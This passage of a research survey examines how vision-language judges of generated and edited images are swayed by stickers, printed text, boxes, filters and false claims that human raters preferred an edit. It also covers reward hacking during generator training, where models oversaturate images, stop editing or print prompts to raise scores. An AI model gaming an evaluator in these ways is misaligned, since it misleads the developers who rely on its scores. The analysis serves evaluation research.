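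|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of high ratings | +0.45 | +0.44 | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.45 |
| Name of the editing model | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Black border | −0.25 | −0.16 | +0.05 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| Printed word | −0.67 | −0.40 | −0.59 | −0.56 | −0.17 |
| Red box | −0.39 | −0.35 | −0.26 | −0.34 | +0.03 |
| Sticker | −0.76 | −0.71 | −0.99 | −1.04 | −0.63 |

#### False claims about other people's opinions

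The false claim raised all three ratings from all five judges. This is the clearest result in the study, because the picture, and therefore its quality, stayed the same.

In pairwise comparison, the note claimed that 90% of human evaluators preferred one of the two edits. The judges' agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the judge, when the note named the edit people had rejected, and rose by 4 to 26 points when it named the one they had preferred.

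One could defend the judges because the claim, if true, would be good evidence of what people like, and they have no way to check it. This defense works better for ratings of overall preference than for ratings of whether an edit followed the instruction, which judges can assess from the pictures.

#### The sticker

The sticker changed every rating from every judge more than any of the six pixel cues did, including the filters applied to the whole picture. Some of this is reasonable. For example, GPT-5.5 lowered its rating for preserved detail by 1.71 points, and an unrequested sticker should count against that rating.

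The lower ratings for following the instruction are harder to justify, since the sticker doesn't touch the edited region. Kimi's ratings fell more for following the instruction (0.99 points) than for preserved detail (0.74). One visible flaw may affect all of a judge's ratings. The judges may also treat every instruction as including an unstated request to change nothing else, which would make the penalty more reasonable.

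The whole-picture filters had weaker effects. The effect of extra saturation did not exceed both baselines for any judge or rating. Extra brightness lowered the total of the three ratings for four of the five judges, even after the researchers removed edits whose instructions could conflict with a change in light or color.

#### Agreement with people

To see whether the cues made judges less accurate, Huang and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with human ratings of the original edits. Excluding the inset, the cues significantly changed the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings in 34 comparisons, lowering it in 33. These decreases occurred in 16 of 45 comparisons (36%) for the boxes, captions and stickers, 13 of 90 (14%) for the pixel cues, and 4 of 30 (13%) for the prompt cues.

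The evidence is strongest for the red box. The researchers tested four cues on two collections with human ratings, and only the box had a significant effect after they corrected for singling out the worst cue. It lowered the rank correlation in nine of ten combinations of judge and collection, by up to 0.21. The box must have affected the scores of some edits more than others, because lowering every score by the same amount would leave the order of the edits, and so the rank correlation, unchanged.

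#### Effects on a leaderboard

If every system's pictures carry the same cue, much of its effect cancels out in a ranking. Huang and colleagues therefore added cues to one system's pictures at a time. Among 17 editing systems, the printed word moved the affected system by 1.5 to 3.6 places on average, depending on the judge. With each of the five judges, it could change which system came first. In a smaller collection with eight systems, none of the cues tested changed the winner.

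Combining judges doesn't remove a bias that they share. The median of the five judges' standardized scores still fell by 0.45 standard deviations with the sticker and rose by 0.16 with the false claim. The effect of the model's name disappeared, because the name had raised some judges' scores and lowered others'. Qwen3-VL-32B, the study's sixth judge, also gave higher scores with the false claim and lower ones with the sticker.

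### FRAME and unverified changes

*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested similar manipulations on generated pictures. Its benchmark, FRAME, has 500 pictures made by DALL-E 3. For many of them, the researchers changed details of the prompt before generating the picture, so that the pictures would range from poor to good matches for the original prompt. Eight judges, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several LLaVA models, scored how well each picture matched its original prompt.

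The eight manipulations were increased brightness, altered midtones, black borders, a beauty filter, boxes around objects, and three kinds of printed text (a keyword, the whole prompt, or the words "Reference Image"). Printing the whole prompt on the picture raised scores most consistently. For pictures of animals, it raised LLaVA-1.5's average from 0.83 to 1.74, but GPT-4.1's only from 1.17 to 1.24. Drawing boxes around objects raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes from 1.14 to 2.05.

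Hwang and colleagues didn't verify that the manipulations were harmless. This matters more for the filters than for the printed prompt. Text across a picture that should have none is unlikely to improve it, so a higher score is a mistake even if the text does no damage. But a filter that brightens a picture may show the requested objects more clearly, and the picture may then deserve a higher score.

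The study also lacks a noise baseline. It counts a manipulation as successful in a domain if the average score rises at all. By this standard, 23 of the 34 combinations of manipulation and domain (about 68%) succeeded against GPT-4o. If the manipulations had no effect and scores varied at random, about 17 of the 34 averages would still rise. The large effects of printed prompts and boxes are convincing, but many of the small ones could be noise.

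Boxes and printed text mostly raised scores in FRAME and lowered them in EditJudgeBias. One possible reason is that the judges had different tasks. FRAME's judges saw one picture and rated its match with the prompt, so a label or a box could help them find the requested object. The judges in EditJudgeBias also saw the source picture, which made the addition look like an unrequested change. FRAME also used older models as judges, which may also explain some of the difference.

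Telling the judge to ignore superficial changes hardly helped. Black borders raised GPT-4.1 mini's scores by 10.4% with the standard instruction and by 10.1% with an explicit warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the increase to 7.4%, but boxes, which had lowered scores by 1.0%, then raised them by 4.1%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the boxes guide the model's attention as it reasons.

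*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that metrics for image captions are sensitive to such changes too. Small spatial edits and changes of phrasing shifted scores by about 6% to 9% on average. When two systems were only 0.7% apart, the shifts reversed their ranking in up to 37% of cases. These metrics scored captions, so the figures may not apply to judges of generated images.

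### A preference for typical-looking pictures

Judges may also favor familiar subjects, a tendency Roy and colleagues call prototypicality bias. Their image pairs don't isolate it, because the more familiar picture, such as a cat shown with the wrong number of branches, also contains a real error. A low score can therefore mean that the judge favors cats, fails to count the branches, or both.

A judge that overlooked the error and had no preference between the animals would choose correctly about half the time. VQAScore's results are consistent with this, at 51% on animals, 47% on people and 55% on objects. Its scores are probabilities, so ties should be rare. Qwen3-VL-4B chose correctly on only 27% to 38% of pairs, but ties may partly explain this, as they may for GPT-5.

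The pairs that show people test social associations instead of typical animals or objects. They combine religion, nationality or sexual orientation with traits such as wealth, intellect and power. One prompt describes "an uneducated person" in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. A judge that rates the stereotypical picture higher could reward generators for producing more such pictures.

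A direct test of invariance would give the judge two correct pictures for the prompt "an animal", one with a cat and one with a cockroach. Preferring the cat would clearly be a fault if the judge had been told to assess only whether each picture matches the prompt, as Roy and colleagues told VLM judges to do. Otherwise, the judge may be correctly predicting users' taste, since most people who ask for "an animal" might rather get a cat.

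### Stable verdicts from judges that ignore the picture

In their study of judges that watch simulated agents, Zhang and colleagues use the term state-conditional invariance for two requirements. The verdict should stay the same when the same events appear in a different form, and it should change when the outcome changes. The second requirement is needed because a judge that gives every picture a 3 would meet the first.

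In one study, researchers recorded successful runs of an agent in a simple grid world, then altered the world so that replaying the same actions failed. The judges saw each run as one composite image or as separate frames. GPT-5.4's verdicts were perfectly consistent between the two formats, but it accepted only 6% of the successful runs. Gemini 3 Flash was less consistent (0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but far more useful, since it told successful runs from failed ones in 67% of cases. Judging by the percentages, each figure appears to rest on only about 18 runs. The pictures also came from a simulator, not an image generator.

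*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) found the same pattern in judges that score text answers about images. GPT-4.1 mini was among the most stable of 26 judges when the researchers made harmless changes to the image, with a stability of 0.887 out of 1. When they replaced the image with a black rectangle, it lowered the answer's score by only about 5% of the possible amount, even though it could no longer check the answer against the image. Its stability may come partly from making little use of the image. Gemini 3 Pro was about as stable (0.889) but lowered the answer's score by 91% of the possible amount when the image was replaced.

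### When the judge supplies the training reward

Whether a bias does harm in training depends on whether the generator can exploit it. Training compares several pictures made for the same prompt. Ban and colleagues turn each picture's reward into

A = (R − μ) / σ

where R is the picture's reward, μ is the average for that prompt, and σ is the spread of rewards in the batch. A bias that adds half a point to every picture also adds half a point to μ and so cancels out. A false claim in the judge's instruction would do little harm in training if it raised all scores equally.

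A bias towards something that varies between pictures doesn't cancel out when their scores are compared. Suppose one picture has the cup in the right place and flat lighting, and deserves a 4. Another has the cup on the wrong side and warm lighting, and deserves a 3. If the judge adds 1.5 points for warm light, the second picture gets 4.5 and training favors it. The generator learns to use warm light and, in this case, to misplace the cup. A bias that lowers scores, such as the reaction to stickers, is usually less dangerous, because the generator only learns to avoid stickers.

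#### Colors, simple scenes and broken objects

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it is supposed to measure. Training with a reward from HPS, a CLIP-based model of human preference, made the pictures vivid and oversaturated, and measures of how well they matched the prompt got worse. When the reward came from an object detector or a fine-tuned VLM that checked the match with the prompt, the scenes became simpler and centered on the requested objects, and measures of visual quality fell.

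All the rewards also led to broken structures, such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, one with such a defect and one without. HPS gave the intact picture a higher score in only 53% of pairs. The fine-tuned VLM gave both pictures the same score in 149 pairs, and equal scores do not train the generator to avoid the defect.

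The oversaturated pictures are compatible with the result in EditJudgeBias, where extra saturation had no effect above the noise. HPS is a different kind of judge, and EditJudgeBias tested only a single increase of 20%. A generator in training can increase saturation much more than that. A judge that passes an invariance test at one strength may still have a bias that training can exploit at another.

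#### Unrequested text and photographic style

Ban and colleagues tried to prevent such problems when they trained their own reward model on about five million human votes. They randomly varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training pictures by up to 5% so that the model would rely less on these features. When they used its score as the only reward for the generator FLUX.2, the score kept rising while the pictures' actual quality leveled off and then fell.

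Adding VLM checks of whether pictures followed their prompts greatly improved the generator, but it still exploited the reward. The researchers examined 205 failures of their best model at that stage and found two recurring faults. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it made pictures look like photographs even when the prompt specified another style, such as a storybook illustration.

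They then had a VLM look for these two faults during training. If it found one, the picture lost any positive preference reward:

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the preference reward after normalization, and v is 1 if the VLM detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. Avoiding faults adds nothing to the reward, so the generator can't raise it just by passing the detector's check. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the generator trained this way beat the original FLUX.2 in 63.5% of comparisons, compared with 52.6% when the detector's verdict was added to the reward instead.

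The detectors didn't improve the generator's overall win rate, which was already 64.2% without them. With them, more of its wins came from clean text and following the prompt more closely, but it lost some of its advantage elsewhere. Averaging the weights of the two generators raised the win rate to 66.0%.

Rewarding a generator only for following the prompt, as judged by a VLM, also works poorly. In the same study, a generator trained this way won 36.6% of comparisons with the original. Its pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style or scenery. Combining this reward with the preference score helped, but the generator then tended to add objects that made the requested content easier to recognize. Given a prompt for toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it also put a solid wooden horse on the table.

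#### Editors that stop editing

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, trained an image editor using a VLM's ratings of how well the editor carried out the instruction and how well it preserved everything else. They first used the average of the two ratings as the reward, and the editor learned to return the input picture almost unchanged. Its overall score on an editing benchmark fell from 7.54 to 1.06, although its visual quality score rose from 7.86 to 8.71.

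The judge need not have made any mistake for this to happen. On a scale from 0 to 1, an untouched picture deserves 0 for the instruction and 1 for preservation, which gives an average of 0.5. A genuine attempt that earns 0.5 and 0.4 averages only 0.45. Zhao and colleagues solved this by multiplying the ratings:

R = E × (0.6 + 0.4 × C)

The untouched picture now gets 0 and the genuine attempt gets 0.38. With this reward, the editor's overall score rose to 7.84.

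Their text-to-image generator learned a different shortcut when the reward measured only whether pictures followed the prompt. Given a short prompt that merely named an object, it drew the object's black shadow. The researchers again multiplied the rating by a term that depends on visual quality. Such formulas prevent the generator from making up for a failed instruction with a high rating on something else, but they don't correct a bias within the instruction rating itself. If the judge gives a higher instruction rating when the prompt appears as text in the picture, as the judges in FRAME did, the generator can still earn a higher reward by printing it there.

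## Transfer of accuracy across domains

Every accuracy figure comes from particular pictures, which particular people compared for a particular purpose. Domain transfer is how far the figure holds when one of these changes. Five kinds of change matter for judges of generated images:

- Newer generators: the test pictures came from a system that draws cups with melted handles, but the judge now sees flawless cups that may be on the wrong side.
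- Another task: the judge did well on pictures made from text and must now compare edits, such as turning the cup blue.
- Another subject or style: the test used photographs of everyday objects, but the new pictures are chemical diagrams.
- Another criterion: the test asked how well pictures fit their prompts, but the developer needs to know whether they are safe to show to children.
- Another audience: the test labels came from one country, but the users live in another.

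Several of these usually change together, so it can be hard to tell which one lowered a judge's accuracy.

### Failed transfer or a harder test

A judge may do worse on new pictures only because they are harder to judge or because their human ratings are noisier. Do, Yoon and colleagues, in *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, give the example of Q-SiT, a model trained to score image quality. Its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with human ratings on one collection of generated pictures but only 0.34 on the ImageReward pictures. They present this as a failure to generalize, but the other judges in their tests lost almost as much between ImageReward and a related collection, AIGIQA-30K:

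| Judge | AIGIQA-30K | ImageReward pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Q-SiT | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| ImageReward | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Even the ImageReward model did much worse on images from its own dataset. Most of Q-SiT's drop must therefore come from the ImageReward ratings, on which people often disagree.

A better test of transfer compares two judges on the same old and new pairs:

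D = (A₁,new − A₁,old) − (A₂,new − A₂,old)

Here A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies of the two judges. If the new pairs are merely harder, both judges should lose accuracy and D should be close to 0. A large D means the change affected one judge much more than the other.

### Newer generators

ImageReward chose the preferred picture in 65.1% of the test pairs from its own collection, but Hu and colleagues measured only 54.0% on the text-to-image pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, whose pictures come from much newer generators. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 61.8% on ImageReward's pairs to 70.5% on the newer ones. ImageReward therefore lost about 20 points relative to Gemini, far too much for a harder test alone to explain.

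The new pairs differ from ImageReward's training data in their labels as well as their generators. Different annotators labeled them, following different rules. Some of the accuracy ImageReward lost on the new pairs may have come from learning the original annotators' preferences.

Other reward models also scored low on the new pairs. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Judge | Built on | Trained on human preferences | Accuracy |
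|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | no | 51.0 |
| ImageReward | BLIP | yes | 54.0 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | yes | 54.7 |
| PickScore | CLIP | yes | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | – | no | 50.4 |
| VQAScore | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | no | 58.3 |
| UnifiedReward | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | yes | 59.8 |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | yes | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | – | no | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | no | 64.1 |

#### Old training data or small models

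Hu and colleagues suggest that several reward models did poorly because they were trained on images from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 2.1. They call this only "one plausible explanation", and model size is another. Among models not trained as reward models, larger versions were usually more accurate. Gemma 3's accuracy rose from 51.7% with 4 billion parameters to 58.3% with 27 billion, and Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 50.4% with 7 billion to 59.1% with 72 billion.

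HPSv3 scores 3.9 points below Qwen3-VL-32B. Its smaller size is enough to explain this gap, without any effect from old training data, because Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of nearly the same size as HPSv3, scores 4.7 points below Qwen3-VL-32B.

The results for ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore are harder to interpret because these models are both older and much smaller, and neither age nor size explains all three results. ImageReward and PickScore date from the same year, yet PickScore is 4.6 points more accurate. PickScore also matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, although it is a much smaller model based on CLIP. It learned from over half a million choices by people who had written the prompts themselves, so the amount and kind of training data may matter as much as its age. To isolate the effect of the data's age, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once on preferences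 between old images and once on the same number of preferences between new ones.

The age of the underlying VLM matters too. Qwen3-VL-8B did as well as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a previous-generation model nine times its size.

Hu and colleagues credit preference training with UnifiedReward's 9.4-point gain over Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the table also gives reason to doubt how much the training contributed. VQAScore scored 7.9 points higher with the same model and no preference training, only by using the probability of "Yes" instead of a written choice. HPSv3 and UnifiedReward are less than two points ahead of VQAScore, a difference that could be due to chance with 1,000 pairs. Much of their apparent gain may come from a finely graded score.

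#### Why EditReward kept up

EditReward, the reward model of Wu and colleagues, is the exception. On edits of a single image, it scored 67.2%, against 66.4% for the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B. EditReward had an advantage because its training data was recent and because Hu and colleagues tested it only on the kind of edit it was trained on.

These advantages don't seem to have made EditReward's training more effective than HPSv3's. Both models started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and EditReward gained 9.4 points over it while HPSv3 gained 9.8. EditReward caught up with Qwen3-VL-32B because Qwen2.5-VL-7B was only 8.6 points behind on these edits before training, compared with 13.7 on text-to-image. EditReward was still well behind GPT-5, which reached 74.3% on the same edits.

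#### Better pictures can be easier to judge

Pictures from newer generators aren't always harder to judge. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to grade generated exam drawings, such as molecules and maps. GPT-5's grades correlated with experts' ratings at 0.89 for Nano Banana Pro, 0.87 for GPT-Image-1.5, 0.82 for Seedream 4.5, 0.80 for FLUX.2 [dev] and 0.78 for Qwen-Image-2512. All five generators date from 2025, and they rank in the same order on the benchmark, from best to worst.

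A likely reason is that weaker generators produce blurred labels and tangled lines, which make it hard to tell what a picture is meant to show. But GPT-5 was answering specific questions about one picture at a time. Choosing between two pictures probably gets harder as generators improve, because the pictures differ less.

### Another task

Reward models for text-to-image generation can fail completely on edits. Do and colleagues tested judges on 444 pairs of edited photographs, made in response to requests that people had posted on Reddit, and on 6,399 pairs from ImageReward. These are the accuracies in percent:

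| Judge | ImageReward pairs | Edited photographs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 52.0 | −14.8 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 50.9 | −14.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 59.2 | 49.6 | −9.7 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 64.4 | +6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.8 | 78.2 | +16.3 |

HPSv3 has the best results of the judges tested on the ImageReward pairs, but it is no better than guessing on the edits. Its D compared with Gemini is −31 points.

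Differences in input partly explain why GPT-4o and Gemini judged edits more accurately than HPSv3 and ImageReward. The two reward models score an image against a text, so they can't compare an edit with the original photograph. If someone asks for a straighter braid and the edit also changes the woman's face, the result may still look good and fit the request. GPT-4o and Gemini had access to the original. But InternVL3-8B, also a general VLM, did no better than the reward models, so access to the original isn't enough to make a model a better judge.

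Q-SiT's accuracy on the edits was only 22.4%, much worse than guessing. It may have given both edits in many pairs the same score, or it may have systematically preferred the edit that people rejected, perhaps because that edit was technically cleaner.

Training on a related task helped only partly. Do and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B on 42,000 examples of generated images and 13,000 of edits, along with reports from specialist tools that measured features such as facial similarity. Its accuracy on the edited photographs rose from 49.6% to 58.6%, still below GPT-4o's. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to a lack of realistic photo edits in the training data.

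Large general-purpose models seem to transfer better between these tasks. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the rankings of 15 VLMs not specifically trained as judges have a rank correlation of about 0.97 between text-to-image generation and editing. This is an easy test of transfer, because the same company collected both sets of labels and some of the same generators made images for both tasks. Still, the result is good evidence that a VLM that judges one task well will usually judge the other well.

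### Another subject or style

A judge's average accuracy on editing hides large differences between kinds of edit. Multimodal RewardBench 2 took its editing prompts from six sources, and these are the accuracies in percent for each:

| Source of the edits | Pairs | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-heavy edits | 114 | 84.6 | 83.3 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 70.2 |
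| RISEBench (edits that need reasoning) | 84 | 82.1 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 71.4 | 52.4 |
| HQ-Edit | 53 | 79.2 | 72.6 | 60.4 | 72.6 | 57.5 |
| Emu-Edit (general edits) | 329 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 60.6 | 65.8 | 53.8 |
| DreamBench | 242 | 70.0 | 71.3 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 59.5 |
| Several source pictures | 178 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 64.6 | 64.9 | 53.7 |

All 16 judges with results did better on text-heavy edits, such as turning a photograph into a poster, than on the general edits from Emu-Edit. Their accuracies ranged from 54% to 85% on the text-heavy edits and from 49% to 76% on the general ones. A misspelled word is plainly wrong, but it is often less clear which of two background changes is better. Some rows contain few pairs, so gaps of several points between judges within a row may be due to chance.

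Accuracy also varies across sets of text-to-image prompts. GPT-4o judged 65.5% of pairs correctly on OneIG-Bench, a general benchmark, but only 52.3% on WISE, whose prompts require knowledge of the world that a judge also needs to tell which image matches.

A developer can use such a breakdown to estimate accuracy for a different mix of work:

A = Σ wₖ Aₖ

where wₖ is the share of the work that belongs to category k and Aₖ is the judge's accuracy there. If 80% of the work is text-heavy edits and 20% combines several pictures, GPT-4o's expected accuracy is 74%. With the shares reversed, it is 67%. This works only if the developer's posters resemble the benchmark's. The variation between subjects was also the reason for the image-dependent prompt weights of Slyman and colleagues.

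#### Exam drawings

GenExam is a larger change of subject. Its 1,000 prompts ask for drawings in ten subjects, including chemistry, music, geography and economics, and a single misplaced atom or note can make a drawing wrong. Each prompt comes with a correct picture and between 3 and 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms. The judge answers the questions while looking at both pictures, then rates spelling, logical consistency and readability. The overall score is

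0.7 × C + 0.1 × (S + L + R)

where C is the weighted share of questions with the answer "yes", and S, L and R are the three ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

To validate their scoring method, Wang and colleagues had five experts rate 250 drawings made by GPT-Image-1. With GPT-5 as the judge, the method's overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the experts' ratings. The correlation was only 0.18 for VQAScore and 0.16 for CLIPScore, so these measures, which were designed to match everyday pictures with their prompts, were almost useless for the drawings.

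The choice of VLM mattered greatly:

| Judge | Answers that matched the experts' (%) | Correlation of overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.4 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (thinking) | 75.1 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.2 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 63.3 | 0.39 |
| Intern-S1 | 57.0 | 0.21 |

Wang and colleagues compare the weakest results with the 50% expected from guessing, but the baseline should be about 60%. GPT-Image-1's drawings met very roughly 60% of the requirements, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right about that often. InternVL3.5 did little better than this baseline, and Intern-S1, a model built for science, did no better.

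GPT-5's success also depended on the questions, which it drafted and three annotators with doctoral-level training checked and corrected. The correct picture helped less than the questions might suggest, since GPT-5 still matched 86.2% of the experts' answers without it. These results don't show that GPT-5 could grade a diagram when asked only for an overall score. The researchers used separate questions for each prompt because a judge given one general instruction often overlooks some of the requirements.

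Other work on technical pictures offers less evidence that its judges are accurate. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) averages the scores of GPT-4o and a Gemini model for scientific figures. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.63 on 46 pairs of pictures, and the researchers are still collecting human ratings. Given GPT-4o's results on exam drawings, agreement with it is weak evidence of accuracy. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) argues that charts need their own test because a good chart must represent its data faithfully as well as look good.

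#### Narrow questions

A small model can be a reliable judge if the question is narrow enough. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Order Is Not Layout*, studied whether generators tend to put whatever the prompt mentions first on the left. For this they needed a judge that could say which of two subjects stood on the left, or which of them was performing an action, and that could also reject unclear pictures. Experts labeled 2,400 pictures from nine generators, and four small VLMs labeled the same pictures:

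| Judge | Cohen's kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.81 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.62 |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 7B | 0.47 |

On the text-to-image preferences of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy of 59.4% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.19, which makes it a poor judge of which picture people prefer. The same model is a good judge of which subject is on the left. The two tasks have different numbers of options, but the gap between their kappas is far too large to be explained by that difference.

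This also helps explain why much stronger models missed swapped positions in FOCUS, where the judge had to detect the swap without being asked about it and then decide how much it should count. A direct question such as "Is the cup to the left of the books?" removes both steps.

Some small judges are unreliable even when the question is narrow. LLaVA-Critic-R1 did worst, although it comes from a family of models trained specifically to evaluate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the generators' tendency to keep to one left-right layout scored 54.9 using LLaVA-Critic-R1's labels, 90.3 using the experts' labels and 94.2 using Qwen3-VL-8B's.

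### Another criterion

A judge that is good at recognizing whether a picture fits its prompt may be bad at recognizing whether it is safe. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, tested this with pairs of pictures in which one was better for a reason that people had checked:

- Alignment: one picture gets an object, attribute, action, position or number wrong.
- Safety: one picture contains violent, disturbing or sexual content.
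- Quality: one picture is blurred or has a distorted face, limb or object.

For a fourth criterion, bias, the judge saw pairs of pictures of people who differed in characteristics such as age, race and gender. It scored how likely each person was to have a certain occupation or course of study. The researchers counted its judgment of a pair as correct if the two scores were nearly equal.

The models date from 2024 or earlier. These are some of the accuracies in percent, first with ties counted as errors and then with ties left out:

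| Judge | Alignment | Safety | Quality | Alignment, without ties | Safety, without ties | Quality, without ties | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 47.3 | 18.8 | 67.3 | 70.1 | 41.3 | 93.5 | 55.0 |
| PickScore | 58.8 | 37.2 | 83.8 | 64.6 | 42.2 | 89.6 | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 22.0 | 24.8 | 12.4 | 50.8 | 50.2 | 51.6 | 83.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 31.3 | 15.2 | 45.8 | 62.7 | 40.9 | 73.2 | 69.9 |
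| GPT-4V | 66.1 | 26.5 | 90.4 | 67.0 | 97.6 | 96.5 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 35.3 | 97.6 | 62.5 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.1 | 13.4 | 11.9 | 55.9 | 78.9 | 70.4 | 57.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that small scoring models such as PickScore judge alignment and quality better than open VLMs, while VLMs are better at judging safety and bias. The best proprietary VLMs also did well on quality. The published version (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds composition and visualization as criteria, and its conclusions are the same.

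Small differences in the table mean little. Claude's accuracy on alignment is higher when ties count as errors than when they are left out, which is impossible if both figures come from the same answers. The figures for two open models have the same problem.

#### Safety and bias

The safety results depend heavily on how one counts ties. GPT-4o gave no winner in about 65% of pairs and was right on all the others, while PickScore usually scored the unsafe picture higher. PickScore seems slightly better if ties count as errors, but with half credit for ties, GPT-4o would score about 68% and PickScore about 43%. Training a model to predict which picture people like for a prompt does little to make it penalize a violent picture if the prompt suggests violence.

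The claim about bias is weaker. LLaVA-1.5 7B had the study's highest result, 83.7%, but scored close to chance on the other three criteria, so its equal scores may show only that it barely distinguishes between pictures. GPT-4V's 79.0% is more convincing because the model also did well elsewhere. *Bias at the End of the Score* describes the fairness of reward models as largely unknown, even though developers use them throughout training.

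Chen and colleagues also tested whether the differences between criteria matter in practice by training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with feedback from six judges and having people rank the resulting generators' images. Of the six generators, the one trained with HPSv2.1 had the best average rank for alignment (2.35) and the worst for safety (2.39). The one trained with Gemini Ultra had an average rank of 1.64 for safety.

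The ranking of model types has held up less well over time. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open VLM, beats PickScore by 5.5 points on the newer text-to-image pairs. The advice for developers to test each criterion separately doesn't depend on these particular models.

#### Numbers or words

MJ-Bench also compared rating scales, and on alignment VLMs were more accurate on average when they answered in numbers than in words. Averaged over 15 VLMs, accuracy was 37.6% on a scale from 0 to 10 and 35.6% on a five-point verbal scale from "extremely poor" to "outstanding". The four proprietary models averaged 63.0% with numbers and 56.0% with words. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that VLMs are generally more accurate and stable when they answer in words.

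For open models, the two averages were almost equal, at 28.4% and 28.2%. Words appeared to work better for two of the three open models that saw both pictures at once. Qwen-VL-Chat, for example, rose from 31.1% to 55.5%. But the study reports the same 31.1% for the order with the preferred picture first, and 73.0% for the reverse order. The change of scale may therefore have altered the model's position bias rather than its ability to judge. The eight open models that scored pictures one at a time did better with numbers, at 21.6% against 17.5% with words. The comparison is somewhat unfair to words, because ties count as errors and a five-point scale produces more ties than an eleven-point one.

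#### Rare cases

Accuracy is especially misleading for criteria that few pictures meet. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) tested automatic methods for detecting cultural values in generated pictures. On one dimension, a method agreed with people in 75% of 40 cases but missed all 10 in which people saw the value. A judge that screens for unsafe pictures could miss every unsafe one and have an even higher accuracy, because most pictures are safe.

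### Another audience

Accuracy is usually measured against a single human verdict. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when two groups of people reach different verdicts. Their benchmark, VOIR DIRE, has 626 generated pictures, half showing American and half showing mainland Chinese food, fashion or architecture. Each comes with a question that calls for a judgment about the scene, which the two groups may make differently. For example, many Americans associate convenience-store food with low quality, while in China it can mean fresh and reliable meals.

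Five American and five Chinese annotators answered each question on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement was good within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. Between the groups, average ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points. The groups did agree on which culture each picture showed, so their disagreement wasn't simply a failure to recognize the content.

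The slight negative correlation (−0.12) comes mainly from differences between the two halves of the benchmark. On average, the American annotators rated the American pictures 2.20 points higher than the Chinese ones, while the Chinese annotators rated the American pictures 0.85 points lower. Within narrower categories, the correlations between the groups were weakly positive, from 0.04 to 0.39. The researchers also chose many questions because the groups were likely to disagree on them, so the overall correlation doesn't measure how much Americans and Chinese differ about pictures in general.

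#### Why there is no single accuracy

Suppose two groups of viewers disagree on a share d of all pairs. On those pairs, any verdict matches at most one group, so a judge's accuracies with the two groups must satisfy

A₁ + A₂ ≤ 2 − d

If two groups of raters disagree on 60% of image pairs, a judge that always agrees with the first group is 100% accurate on that group's labels and 40% accurate on the other's. On labels drawn from both groups, the same judge is 70% accurate if each group supplies half the labels and 94% accurate if the first group supplies nine in ten. A single accuracy is therefore undefined until someone specifies how much each group's preferences count.

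Averaging the groups' ratings doesn't solve this. If one group gives a picture 1 and the other gives it 5, the average is 3, which nobody chose. A judge that gave every picture a 3 would then look accurate.

#### How six judges responded

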